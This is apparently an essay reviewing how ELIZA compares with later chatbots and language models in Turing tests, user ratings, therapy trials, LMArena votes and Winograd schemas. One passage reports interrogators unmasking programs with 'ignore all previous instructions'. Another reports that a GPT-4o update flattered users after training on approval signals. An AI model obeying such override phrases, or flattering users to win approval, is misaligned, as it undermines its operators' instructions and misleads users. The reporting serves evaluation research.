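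| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 17% of 95 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% of 151 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% of 107 | 76% of 147 | |
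| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% of 150 |

Across the two five-minute samples, ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games, GPT-4o 21 per cent and GPT-4.5 with a persona 73 per cent. Interrogators were assigned ELIZA or GPT-4o at random, so the comparison between those two is fair, and they effectively tied. ELIZA won 31 of 133 games and GPT-4o 27 of 125, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in GPT-4o's favour to 12 points in ELIZA's.

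This is the best experimental support for the claim about scripted programs. Interrogators found GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally human, even though GPT-4o could write a sonnet and add two five-digit numbers and ELIZA could do neither. But GPT-4o is not the kind of understanding system Wilks and Catizone had in mind, and nobody had given it a character to play.

GPT-4.5 without a persona did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either sample, but it probably did seem somewhat more human. If we combine the samples, it won 50 of 141 games, a win rate about 12 percentage points higher than ELIZA's, and the confidence interval for the difference just excludes zero.

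More time did not help the interrogators identify GPT-5, though it may have helped them a little in general. Among people recruited from Prolific, ELIZA's score fell from 27 per cent in the short games to 17 per cent in the long ones, and LLaMa's fell from 65 to 56 per cent. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest a real effect, unless the second group of recruits was better at the task.

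In games with a five-minute limit, interrogators judged ELIZA less accurately when the game lasted longer. They could stop as soon as they had decided, so the games in which they quickly recognised ELIZA as a program probably ended early.

### "I don't think AI would be so rude"

Nearly a quarter of interrogators preferred ELIZA to a real person. In 2023 Jones and Bergen suggested three reasons for such judgements. ELIZA lacks the wordy, helpful manner that people associate with language models. Its noncommittal replies contain no false information to catch. And some interrogators said the witness was "too bad" to be a current AI model.

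Only the second reason would have applied when ELIZA was new. The other two depend on what people expect of machines, and ChatGPT has changed those expectations in ELIZA's favour. In the three-party test, one interrogator chose ELIZA because "they were sarcastic", and another thought that an AI would not be so rude. DOCTOR was meant to sound like a therapist when it ignored a question and asked another, but to people used to helpful AI assistants it can sound like a student who is bored with the experiment.

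ELIZA scored lower in visitors' first games on the website, which fits this explanation, because visitors who had already met several language models there would have had a clearer idea of how a modern program writes. But there were only 39 first games, so the difference may be due to chance.

Interrogators in 2024 were trying to identify a machine, and more than three-quarters of them identified ELIZA as one within five minutes, despite whatever it gained from seeming unlike ChatGPT. They mostly cited its unnatural responses and its failure to follow the conversation, as one would expect from its rules.

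### What people asked

Interrogators often made small talk. They asked witnesses about their day or where they lived in 27 per cent of the games that Jones and Bergen sampled from the website, 36 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in the three-party test. The kinds of questions Turing had imagined, such as those on arithmetic or chess, became less common. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in 23 per cent of games on the website and 12 per cent in the three-party test. The researchers sorted questions slightly differently each time, so the trend is approximate.

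Visitors to the website who made small talk, asking about the weather, opinions or daily activities, were among the least likely to reach the right verdict. Those who switched to another language did particularly well. In 2024, interrogators who asked about logic or maths were right in 78 per cent of games, and those who asked about human experiences were right in 75 per cent.

By the time of the three-party test, asking about human experiences had become one of the worst ways to identify the program. Jones and Bergen point out that language models train on a lot of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried to override the program's instructions with "ignore all previous instructions". In 1991, Joseph Weintraub had suggested typing gibberish to expose his own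 program.

These results don't prove that the questions made the difference. Interrogators who accused the witness of being a machine were right in 80 per cent of games in 2024, but many of them had presumably already decided before making the accusation. Skilled interrogators may also both choose unusual questions and be good at reading the answers. To test whether the questions matter, an experimenter would have to tell some interrogators what to ask.

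Interrogators often explained their verdicts by citing how the witness wrote. Linguistic style, which includes spelling, tone and slang, accounted for 35 per cent of reasons on the website, 43 per cent in 2024 and 27 per cent in the three-party test. Only 10 per cent of reasons in 2024 concerned knowledge or reasoning. These categories are rough, since the two people who sorted the 2024 reasons agreed on only about half of the labels.

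Style is also an unreliable guide. Interrogators on the website took witnesses for machines when their style was too formal or too informal, and when their grammar was too good or unconvincingly bad. In the three-party test, interrogators were more accurate when they judged a witness by how it handled questions. One complained that a witness "always asks question back", which DOCTOR does in most conversations. Interrogators were also right more often when they took ignorance as a sign of a person, since language models tend to display more knowledge than a person would.

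### Instructions written by hand

Jones and Bergen wrote the Dragon prompt after studying earlier games. It tells the model that it heard about the website on TikTok and is not taking the game very seriously. The character is young and "kind of sassy", types in lower case, makes spelling mistakes, swears now and then, and never uses a full sentence when a word or two will do. The character also knows little, is bad at maths and speaks only the languages on its list. The prompt gives the model a name, a location, the time and recent news, and the 2024 version also lists current hit songs.

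The software also delayed every program's replies, including ELIZA's. In 2024, a 30-character answer to a 50-character question arrived after at least 11 seconds, most of which simulated typing time.

Scriptwriters had used such devices for decades to excuse the limited knowledge of programs such as PARRY and Goostman. GPT-4.5's persona instead helped to hide how much the model knew. For example, a model playing a nineteen-year-old who is bad at maths can decline a sum that it could easily do.

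Jones and Bergen deny that the persona makes the result a superficial trick. Every program needs instructions, they argue, and ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. A researcher could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They add that a program in a three-party test has to seem more human than the real person beside it, which such tricks alone would not achieve.

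The comparison with ELIZA is only partly convincing. DOCTOR's script contains all or most of the words in its replies, whereas the Dragon prompt describes a manner of speaking and the model composes its own answers. The argument about the real person is also weaker than it looks, because nobody had coached that person. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if somebody had told them to act like an introverted teenager who uses slang.

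GPT-4o's results show how much a score can depend on the prompt. In a later version of the 2024 paper, under the same title, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave it that study's persona, and undergraduates judged it to be human in 77 per cent of games, against 71 per cent for real people. By the conversion above, this would be a win rate of about 53 per cent in a three-party test. Without a persona, GPT-4o won 17 per cent of its three-party games against undergraduates. Changing a model's instructions does not remove its knowledge or reasoning skill, so a score that can change this much with the prompt is a poor measure of either.

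Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but perhaps lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take". The Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context* is relevant here because the researchers asked the language model to write its own persona. It described a Finn between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question, and whose aim is not to seem intelligent or helpful. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer.

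The model, ChatGPT 5.2, then took part in 36 games. Seventeen judges correctly identified the person, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. So a recent model can work out what a human character should sound like, at least when asked to. The sample is small enough that judges in general could still be right up to about two-thirds of the time.

The Finnish test had no ELIZA to show that judges were attentive, but their mistakes show it almost as well. In one game a judge asked both witnesses what advice they would give to their ten-year-old selves. One recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other said in colloquial Finnish that things don't always work out. The judge wrongly took the second for the person because of a missing comma and a slang verb form. Judges relied on colloquial language in 23 of their assessments, of which 2 were correct, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. Random guesses would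 be right about half the time, whereas these judges were looking carefully at a cue that the model had learned to imitate.

### Thirty-six out of thirty-seven

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They brought participants together at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, put interrogators and witnesses in separate rooms, and set no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games.

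They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, and interrogators misidentified the two in 21 of 37 games. The program caused only one mistake, though by Turing's standard it should have caused about as many as the man did.

Temtsin and colleagues think that five-minute limits may explain why language models passed in other studies. Their own games had no time limit, and interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer. However, they found no significant link between the length of a game and the accuracy of the verdict. GPT-5 and LLaMa did about as well as people from Prolific in 15-minute games. The Finnish games, which also had no time limit, lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and their verdicts were close to chance.

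The prompt is a more likely cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at their university but to answer "in formal language" and make frequent grammatical errors. Few students write to each other like that. The Dragon prompt and the Finnish one both called for casual writing. But the model was also older than those in the three-party tests, and nobody has tried the same prompt under Jones and Bergen's conditions, so this explanation is untested.

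Temtsin and colleagues object that the Dragon persona, a silly young person who knows little, leads interrogators to make the same allowances as Eugene Goostman's persona did. This is a reasonable complaint about what a pass means, but it does not help interrogators who meet such a character online, where anybody can choose the persona.

They did not test ELIZA, but they write that it has done better in an imitation game than "state-of-the-art LLM-based chatbots". In Jones and Bergen's tests, ELIZA outscored at most the language models with weak prompts or no persona, and its lead over the best of those was always small enough that it could be due to chance. Language models with a good persona beat it easily.

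### Machines as judges

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave programs 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party conversations and asked them which witness in each pair was human. The programs could not ask questions of their own. The original interrogators had been right on 54.6 per cent of these pairs. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 78 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 76 per cent.

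Both language models identified ELIZA every time, so the text held enough evidence to tell ELIZA from a person even when an interrogator had chosen wrongly. The interrogators had a harder task than the models, since they had to think up questions and follow two conversations under a time limit, but ELIZA won these games because people overlooked or misread the evidence.

The commercial detector GPTZero had the highest overall score, 89 per cent, but scored only 59 per cent on ELIZA. It looks for text that a language model would be likely to produce, and ELIZA's replies don't fit that pattern. Hager and colleagues conclude that it detects language models more than it detects AI in general. The interrogator who thought no AI would be so rude made much the same mistake.

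The persona also made the other two machine judges less accurate. Opus 4.6 judged 96 per cent of pairs correctly when the program had no persona, and 59 per cent when it had one. Human accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same, probably because a persona changes what a model says more than the statistical pattern of its words. The best judges were also newer than the models they judged, and may have seen similar text in training.

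Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond pass or fail* that when a judge fails to detect a machine, either its text no longer differs from a person's in any identifying way, or the judge has missed the difference. To test this, they had more than 3,800 people judge written answers to questions about short stories, not live conversations. The judges could tell GPT-4's answers from human ones fairly well, but they did only slightly better than chance when picking the human answer from a pair in which GPT-5 had written the other.

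A simple statistical classifier could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4's. It relied largely on typing errors, dense punctuation and repetition, without needing to assess whether either writer had understood the story.

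## Ratings by people who know they are talking to a machine

Weizenbaum (1967) described ELIZA's best-known user, his secretary, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After typing a few sentences in front of him, she turned and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

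Later versions of the story are more dramatic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, Weizenbaum's secretary "insisted" that he leave. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) counts her among the people ELIZA deceived, although by Weizenbaum's account she knew it was a program.

In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) tried to identify the secretary. They found that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" whose conversation Weizenbaum published. Their team discussed whether the women were fictional or a mixture of several users, because Weizenbaum enjoyed tricking people and then revealing the trick. Someone who worked with him in the 1980s said that his secretary had introduced them to ELIZA at MIT, and that she was the original young lady. In the MIT archives, the team found only lists of support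 staff. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they now believed they knew the secretary's name "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her.

So she very probably existed and used the program. What happened in the room is less certain, because the only account comes from Weizenbaum, who used it to make two different points. In 1967 he offered it as evidence that the program kept up an illusion of understanding, and by 1976 he was using it to illustrate how quickly people became emotionally involved with a computer. We can't learn what she felt from the published conversation either, because it differs from a draft dated 22 March 1965. In the draft, the patient hopes to get along with her father and never mentions her mother, but in the printed version she hopes to get along with her mother.

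Intimate remarks to ELIZA are also hard to interpret because Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and "under no circumstances to deviate from that role". The replies quickly got worse when users left the role. Somebody who typed a sad sentence may have been confiding in the program or following instructions.

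Weizenbaum thought an odd reply may at first make the other party seem cleverer, because the user thinks up a deeper reason for it. Once those reasons become too far-fetched or contradict each other, he wrote, the user's whole image of the other party "may crumble".

In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum recalled that many psychiatrists near MIT were "instant converts" to ELIZA who urged him to develop it for their field. Gardner Quarton, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues were more cautious, and Weizenbaum worked with them. Quarton's group published two papers under the title *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input* (1967), which present the computer as a tool for studying how two people communicate. In one exchange, a subject reports being very depressed, and the program asks to hear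 more about these feelings. The subject says the feelings usually start on going to work, and the program asks for a little more detail. Such replies would suit almost any complaint, but that hardly matters if the researcher is studying the person's side of the conversation.

### Six programs, scored out of 100

In 2012 Shah and colleagues collected scores for ELIZA and five later chatbots from 116 people, mostly students in Britain, Spain and China. The judges chatted with the programs online and scored each one's conversational ability from 0 (poor and machine-like) through 50 (good but still machine-like) to 100 (humanlike).

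The researchers told the judges that ELIZA was a program, because they had no time to disguise its website. The other five had numbers instead of names, and the instructions allowed for the possibility that a judge would decide a hidden person was typing. ELIZA was therefore the only one that judges knew to be a machine. This may have lowered its ratings, since the top mark on the scale meant human.

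| Program | Where its replies come from, or whom it plays | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | A web copy of the therapist | 24.9 |
| Ultra Hal | About 3,000 hand-written rules and 15 million stored sentences | 40.2 |
| JFred | Rules | 46.4 |
| Elbot | Plays a robot that studies human beings | 49.1 |
| Cleverbot | Things that earlier users typed | 62.2 |
| Eugene Goostman | Plays a 13-year-old boy | 63.6 |

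These averages include only the judges who gave their sex, between 83 and 94 judges for each program. Shah and colleagues write that Elbot and Goostman were significantly better than ELIZA, but the significance tests in their table seem to compare men's scores with women's. The table includes a test result for ELIZA, which would make no sense if the tests compared each program with ELIZA.

Goostman scored nearly 39 points more than ELIZA, which is still too large a gap to be due to chance. Even if the standard deviation of the gap across the 90 judges were 50 points, the standard error of the average gap would be about 5 points.

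The comparison is not entirely fair to ELIZA. The judges could ask anything, whereas Weizenbaum had told his users to stay in the role of a patient. The copy was also clumsy. When Huma Shah, who led the study, told it that it would help to know what it thought about thinking, it replied, "Do you wish to to know what me?"

The study shows that chatbot developers had found ways to please people more than ELIZA did, but it cannot show that scripts please people more than understanding does, because none of the six systems was built to understand in the way that Winograd's and Woods's were. Cleverbot, which did about as well as Goostman, did not even depend on a hand-written script. Its developer, Rollo Carpenter, explained that it reuses what one user types as a reply to another. People tell Cleverbot that it is a bot and they are human, so it tells other people that they are bots and it is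 human. When it started ending conversations suddenly, as people do, users asked where it thought it was going, and it then used the same line to keep other users from leaving.

One judge's long comments show what a score might reflect. He gave ELIZA 10 points and called it "very irritating" because it could not follow even a simple conversation. Elbot could not keep a discussion going either, and he noticed that it hid this by changing the subject with sensational remarks, such as one about a conspiracy to replace all robots with human beings. He still gave it 50 points, because it was "not irritating at all" and rather funny.

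He was harder on Goostman, the best program on average, and gave it 20, complaining that it talked the most and listened the least. When he joked about a man who found a dog cage and then discovered he was on the wrong side of the bars, it answered, "No, we don't have a dog at home."

Judges disagreed widely. One gave ELIZA 100 and gave Elbot and Ultra Hal 10 each, reporting that ELIZA expressed emotion appropriately. A teenage boy gave JFred 100 and both ELIZA and Goostman 0. Judges whose first language was not English gave Goostman 69 on average, while native speakers gave it 53, perhaps because the non-native speakers noticed fewer of its odd phrases. Shah and colleagues describe higher scores from non-native speakers as a general pattern, but native speakers rated Elbot slightly higher. Judges gave a single score from 0 to 100, so each had to decide whether to reward humour, relevance,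 grammar or warmth.

### Asking whether it helped

In 1967 Weizenbaum set a more demanding standard, writing that we feel understood when somebody asks relevant questions and finally answers our question or solves our problem. DOCTOR can ask relevant questions with luck, but it has no means of solving anything. He said he did not intend to pursue its use in therapy.

Psychologists at the University of Manchester later used ELIZA as the comparison program in trials of a self-help chatbot called Manage Your Life Online (MYLO). Like ELIZA, MYLO encourages people to talk about a problem, but its questions come from the method of levels, a therapy in which the therapist asks more about how a client is thinking and feeling at that moment than about the details of the problem.

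In a sample conversation, a user writes that their mother is ill and that this makes them sad and frustrated. MYLO picks out "sad" and asks how that feeling is right now. When the user mentions feeling helpless, it asks why this is important. Some of its questions fit less well. When the user says they know they cannot cure the illness, MYLO asks, "What would benefit you from being able to do this?"

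Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* that MYLO looks for key terms and themes in what the user types and responds with questions. By that description, it is closer to ELIZA than to SHRDLU. The trials therefore compare two programs that respond to keywords, though MYLO's questions are designed to help people think through a problem.

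These studies are still useful here because they measured several things separately. Participants rated how helpful the program was, how distressed they felt about their problem, and how far it had been resolved. They also completed a standard questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. PARADISE, the method for scoring travel systems, had also measured users' satisfaction separately from their success at the task.

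In the first trial, reported in *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)*, Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 48 students to one of the two programs. Distress, depression, anxiety and stress all fell in both groups. Students found MYLO more helpful and reported more progress with their problems. Those who had expected more from computer-based help also tended to find MYLO more helpful, so the ratings may partly reflect their expectations.

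Bird, Mansell and colleagues (2018), in *Manage Your Life Online*, ran a larger trial online, mostly with students. In it, 85 people used MYLO and 86 used ELIZA. They could stop whenever they liked, though the researchers suggested at least 15 minutes. MYLO's users stayed for 13 minutes on average and ELIZA's for 5.

People again rated MYLO significantly more helpful than ELIZA. But average distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 6.42 to 5.12 with MYLO and from 6.34 to 5.47 with ELIZA, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Symptom scores did not differ significantly between the groups either. MYLO's users reported more progress with their problem straight after the session, but ELIZA's users made more progress over the next two weeks.

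This result does not prove that the programs worked equally well, because the trial may have been too small to detect a modest advantage for MYLO. Immediately after the session, MYLO's users were on average 0.35 points less distressed than ELIZA's. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the spread of the scores, runs from about 0.4 points in ELIZA's favour to 1.1 in MYLO's. The figures for two weeks later are weaker evidence, because only 67 of the 171 people answered. For the rest, Bird and colleagues reused the earlier score, as though nothing had changed.

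Bennion and colleagues repeated the comparison with people aged 51 to 90, recruited through the University of the Third Age, a movement for retired people who want to keep learning. They gave ELIZA the same screen layout as MYLO, so that people would judge the conversation rather than the design. Ninety-four people provided complete results, 47 for each program.

| Average, from 0 to 10 | MYLO | ELIZA |
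|---|---|---|
| Distress before the session | 6.17 | 6.02 |
| Distress just after | 3.68 | 4.45 |
| Distress two weeks later | 3.21 | 4.23 |
| Problem resolved, two weeks later | 3.77 | 3.04 |
| Helpfulness, just after | 2.94 | 1.43 |
| Would use it again, just after | 4.21 | 2.45 |

As before, MYLO's users found their program more helpful and were more willing to use it again. This time they were also less distressed two weeks later, though the difference was barely statistically significant and the study tested many outcomes. The programs did not differ significantly in how far people's problems had been resolved or in symptom scores.

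Neither program impressed its users much. Users rated ELIZA's helpfulness at 1.43 out of 10 on average, though their distress fell by more than a point and a half.

They may have been right. None of the three trials had a group that used no program. The researchers recruited people with a current problem, and many such problems ease by themselves. Bird and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out natural recovery. They think the immediate fall in distress, after about ten minutes, is less likely to reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be lower the next time. But writing about a worry might also lower distress, and the trials had no group that wrote on a blank page.

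In Bennion and colleagues' study, participants who said their problem was closer to a solution also tended to rate their program as more helpful, with a correlation of 0.61. But each participant gave both answers in the same sitting, so a good mood could have raised both.

ELIZA lost the helpfulness ratings in all three trials. Its users had come with a real problem, and many left within minutes when they had no time limit. A persona that excuses ignorance is less of an advantage when the user wants help.

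### Sensible, specific or popular

By 2020, scripted chatbots were competing with large neural networks that had learned to converse from examples. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes one of these networks, Google's Meena, and compares it with several existing chatbots, including Cleverbot and Mitsuku, the scripted program that had won five Loebner Prizes.

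Paid raters judged whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to what the other person had just said. If someone says that they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit almost any remark. A reply about Roger Federer would count as both. Each chatbot's score was the average of its percentage of sensible replies and its percentage of specific replies.

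People scored 86 per cent, Meena 79, and both Mitsuku and Cleverbot 56. Google had designed the measure and was judging its own program, but the researchers showed why the second question was needed. They made a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70 per cent of its replies sensible, so on that question alone it would have beaten DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, which scored 62 per cent.

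Later that year, however, Mitsuku easily won a public vote against BlenderBot, a neural chatbot from Facebook. Pandorabots, the company behind Mitsuku, had renamed it Kuki and arranged a long conversation between the two programs. They appeared as animated characters while the public watched online and voted for the better one.

This was weaker evidence than Google's study because Kuki's own company ran the event. The voters also watched a performance and could not question either program. Two chatbots talking to each other rarely test whether either has understood, as the 1972 conversation between PARRY and DOCTOR showed. Kuki, however, had a consistent character and jokes that a person had written, which are advantages in front of an audience.

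In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams, people at home asked their smart speaker for a chat and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. They knew they were talking to a machine and could stop at any time. Teams mixed hand-written dialogue, which let them control where a conversation went, with neural network replies that could respond to things nobody had planned for.

Abigail See and Christopher Manning of Stanford University studied the second kind in *Understanding and Predicting User Dissatisfaction in a Neural Generative Chatbot* (2021). Their network often repeated itself, ignored what users said or made things up. Many of these errors followed unclear remarks, which are common when people speak to a device in a noisy home, but the network also reasoned badly when users had been clear. Such errors help to explain why the winning teams of that period still relied mainly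 on rules, since a scriptwriter could at least check each sentence before a user heard it.

### Votes on language models

Language models soon made fewer such mistakes, and the public began to rate them on a much larger scale. On the website LMArena, earlier called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models. Every visitor knows that both replies come from machines.

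In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the site's researchers asked how far votes depended on presentation. They added the differences in style between the two replies to the statistical model behind the ranking. In simplified form, it became

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Style covered length and formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The researchers used the votes to estimate a weight w for each of these features. If two models were equally strong, a positive weight for length would mean that the longer reply was more likely to win.

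Length had the largest effect. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for style, some smaller models with long, heavily formatted answers fell, including GPT-4o mini, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment may remove too much, because the extra content sometimes makes a longer answer better. Researchers cannot tell from the votes alone whether that content is useful explanation or padding.

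Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 showed how much a model's manner could affect its ratings. Meta announced that one of the models, Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena, but the version ranked there was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which the experimental version often wrote long, chatty replies full of emojis. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd.

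The two versions were related models with different training, so style may not explain the whole drop. But the result resembles that of the Turing tests, where GPT-4.5 passed for human far more often with a persona than without one.

Later that month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

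A language model that praises a bad plan gives people the same kind of satisfaction as DOCTOR did. DOCTOR repeated people's own words back to them and almost never disagreed, and a reader in a friendly mood could take this for insight. In both cases people can know they are using a machine and still respond to its manner, as the judge who enjoyed Elbot's conspiracy theories did.

Unlike DOCTOR, which has nothing to offer without its therapist's manner, GPT-4o could still translate a letter or correct a program without the flattery. A vote for a language model may therefore reward a correct answer, a pleasant style or both. Many visitors to LMArena bring real tasks, and some can tell whether the answer is right. Shah's judges could not check answers this way, because a chat about robots or guinea pigs has no correct outcome.

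Ratings also influence language models in a way they never influenced ELIZA. Weizenbaum improved DOCTOR by rewriting its rules himself, and he could decide that a popular reply was a bad one. When a company trains a model on users' approval, the model learns to produce whatever they approve of, including flattery, unless another part of the training counteracts this. Cleverbot is a closer precursor than ELIZA because it also learned from its users. It picked up the line that discouraged people from leaving from users who were enjoying themselves, not from Carpenter.

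## Trick questions and tasks with right answers

A likeable manner can win a program a vote or a high rating, but it helps little with some inputs. Joseph Weintraub suggested typing gibberish or repeating a question to expose his own program in 1991, but the contest's rules barred both.

Gibberish can expose a template program because the template copies whatever fills the gap in its pattern, and the program cannot check whether that text means anything. The rule that turns "you hate me" into "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU" would turn "you glorbish me" into "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I GLORBISH YOU", where a person would ask what the word meant. Weintraub's program did much the same with ordinary English. When a judge typed a long sentence about the whimsy of poets, it put "How do you know" in front, changed the pronouns and sent the sentence back. Shieber reports that computer experts could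 readily tell the 1991 programs from the people, and that anyone who knew ELIZA could easily spot many of the programs' techniques.

Repeating a question exploits the program's poor memory. A person asked the same question a third time will usually ask what was wrong with the first two answers. DOCTOR moves to the next template on its list, so its wording changes, but it does not detect the repetition. A scriptwriter can add a rule that catches exact repeats, but the interrogator can get round it by rewording the question.

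Neither method measures what a program can do. A useful program might also respond to gibberish in a way no person would. Simple questions of fact test more of a program's abilities.

### Camels and shoeboxes

In June 2014, after the announcement that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*. He had asked a web version of the program which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest. It replied that it couldn't make a choice right now, and asked where he was from. He asked how many legs a camel has, and it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It said a millipede has "just two" and joked about mutants from Chernobyl. When he asked about an ant, it repeated its answer about the camel word for word.

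The replies suggest that the words "how many legs" trigger one of a few comic answers, whatever the animal. The question about Everest probably matched a pattern for any choice between two things, which triggered an all-purpose excuse. Goostman's makers could have added the right answer for camels, but not for every comparison. An interrogator can ask which of two objects is bigger, and a thousand familiar objects make 499,500 pairs. Someone who knows the rough size of each object can answer for any pair. A program could do the same with a table of a thousand sizes, but it would then be looking up facts and reasoning from them, as LUNAR did with moon rocks.

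Longer questions caused a different failure. Aaronson asked whether Turing, "brilliant though he was", had failed to foresee that judges might not think to ask such basic questions. The reply began, "I don't think alan turing brilliant although this guy was had trouble imagining". The program had put most of his question into a template that needed something shorter, as ELIZA did with the spoon.

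Goostman's persona was little help here. A foreign boy of 13 may not know much about politics or use English articles correctly, but he knows that a camel has four legs. PARRY's strategy of using a character to excuse the program's mistakes works when the character could plausibly make them, so an interrogator can defeat it by asking about things that everybody knows.

The program did better when its makers had apparently expected the question. When Aaronson asked whether it showed anything that ELIZA had not, it called ELIZA a "break-thru" and called later chatbots weak parodies. Aaronson said this was the first sensible thing it had said. It replied that it must have forgotten saying so, and asked about his job.

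This was a demonstration, not a blind test, because Aaronson knew he was talking to a program and had no human partner for comparison. He may also have used an old version. Some of his readers objected that he had ignored the program's repeated questions about his work, which could have made him look like the machine. When he then told it he was a theoretical computer scientist, it answered that it had a nice Celeron-667, a computer processor, and played games on it.

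Slate (2014) explained that Goostman's strategy was to stop the judge from controlling the conversation, so that prepared text could fill the time. One of its programmers, Vladimir Veselov, seems to have agreed that the contest was easy, since Aaronson quotes him as saying that its conditions "made it simpler" and that there had been "no scientific breakthrough". In *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber wrote that anyone slightly familiar with chatbots could quickly tell that Goostman was one.

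### One word in a sentence

Aaronson had to invent his questions and judge the answers himself. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that anyone could mark and that left no room for evasion. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that free conversation is a poor test because it is so adaptable. They found puns, quotations, jokes and emotional outbursts in the Loebner transcripts, but few direct answers to questions. An interrogator can only respond to evasion with more conversation, and five minutes is too short for that. Even after a long conversation, two people reading the same transcript may judge it differently.

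Levesque and colleagues also disliked the deception. A machine cannot answer "How tall are you?" as a person would without inventing a body. They thought a machine should be able to show it can think without pretending to be someone else.

Their alternative was the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. Each sentence mentions two people or things and contains a pronoun that could refer to either, and the differing words determine which one it refers to. In their best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the question is "What is too big?"

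The answer is the trophy. If we change "big" to "small" in both places, the answer becomes the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so we can't use grammar to work out which object "it" means. We use our knowledge that an object won't fit inside a container if the object is too big or the container is too small.

Examiners choose one sentence from each pair at random, so any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the first object mentioned, will be right about half the time. Asked "What is too big?", DOCTOR would reply "WHY DO YOU ASK", which is passable in conversation but would earn no points on this test.

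The method is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In 1972 he gave the example of councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Here "they" refers to the councillors, but it refers to the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated".

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Levesque and colleagues rejected one about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills cannot be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They also rejected one in which a racing car passes a school bus because it is going "fast", since a program could simply associate racing cars with speed. They thought good schemas would be "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of English text would not help a program much.

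### The contest that nobody won

The only public contest took place in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, report that four teams entered six systems for a $25,000 prize. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, most of them from published writing, and systems that did well would advance to a second round of true Winograd schemas. To win, a system had to get at least 90 per cent right in both rounds and come close to human accuracy. People who tried the problems beforehand scored above 90 per cent.

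Two systems from one team had the best score, 58 per cent, after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files. Before that, nobody had scored more than about 48 per cent. Guessing would have scored a little under half, because some problems had more than two possible answers. The organisers cancelled the second round because no system had qualified.

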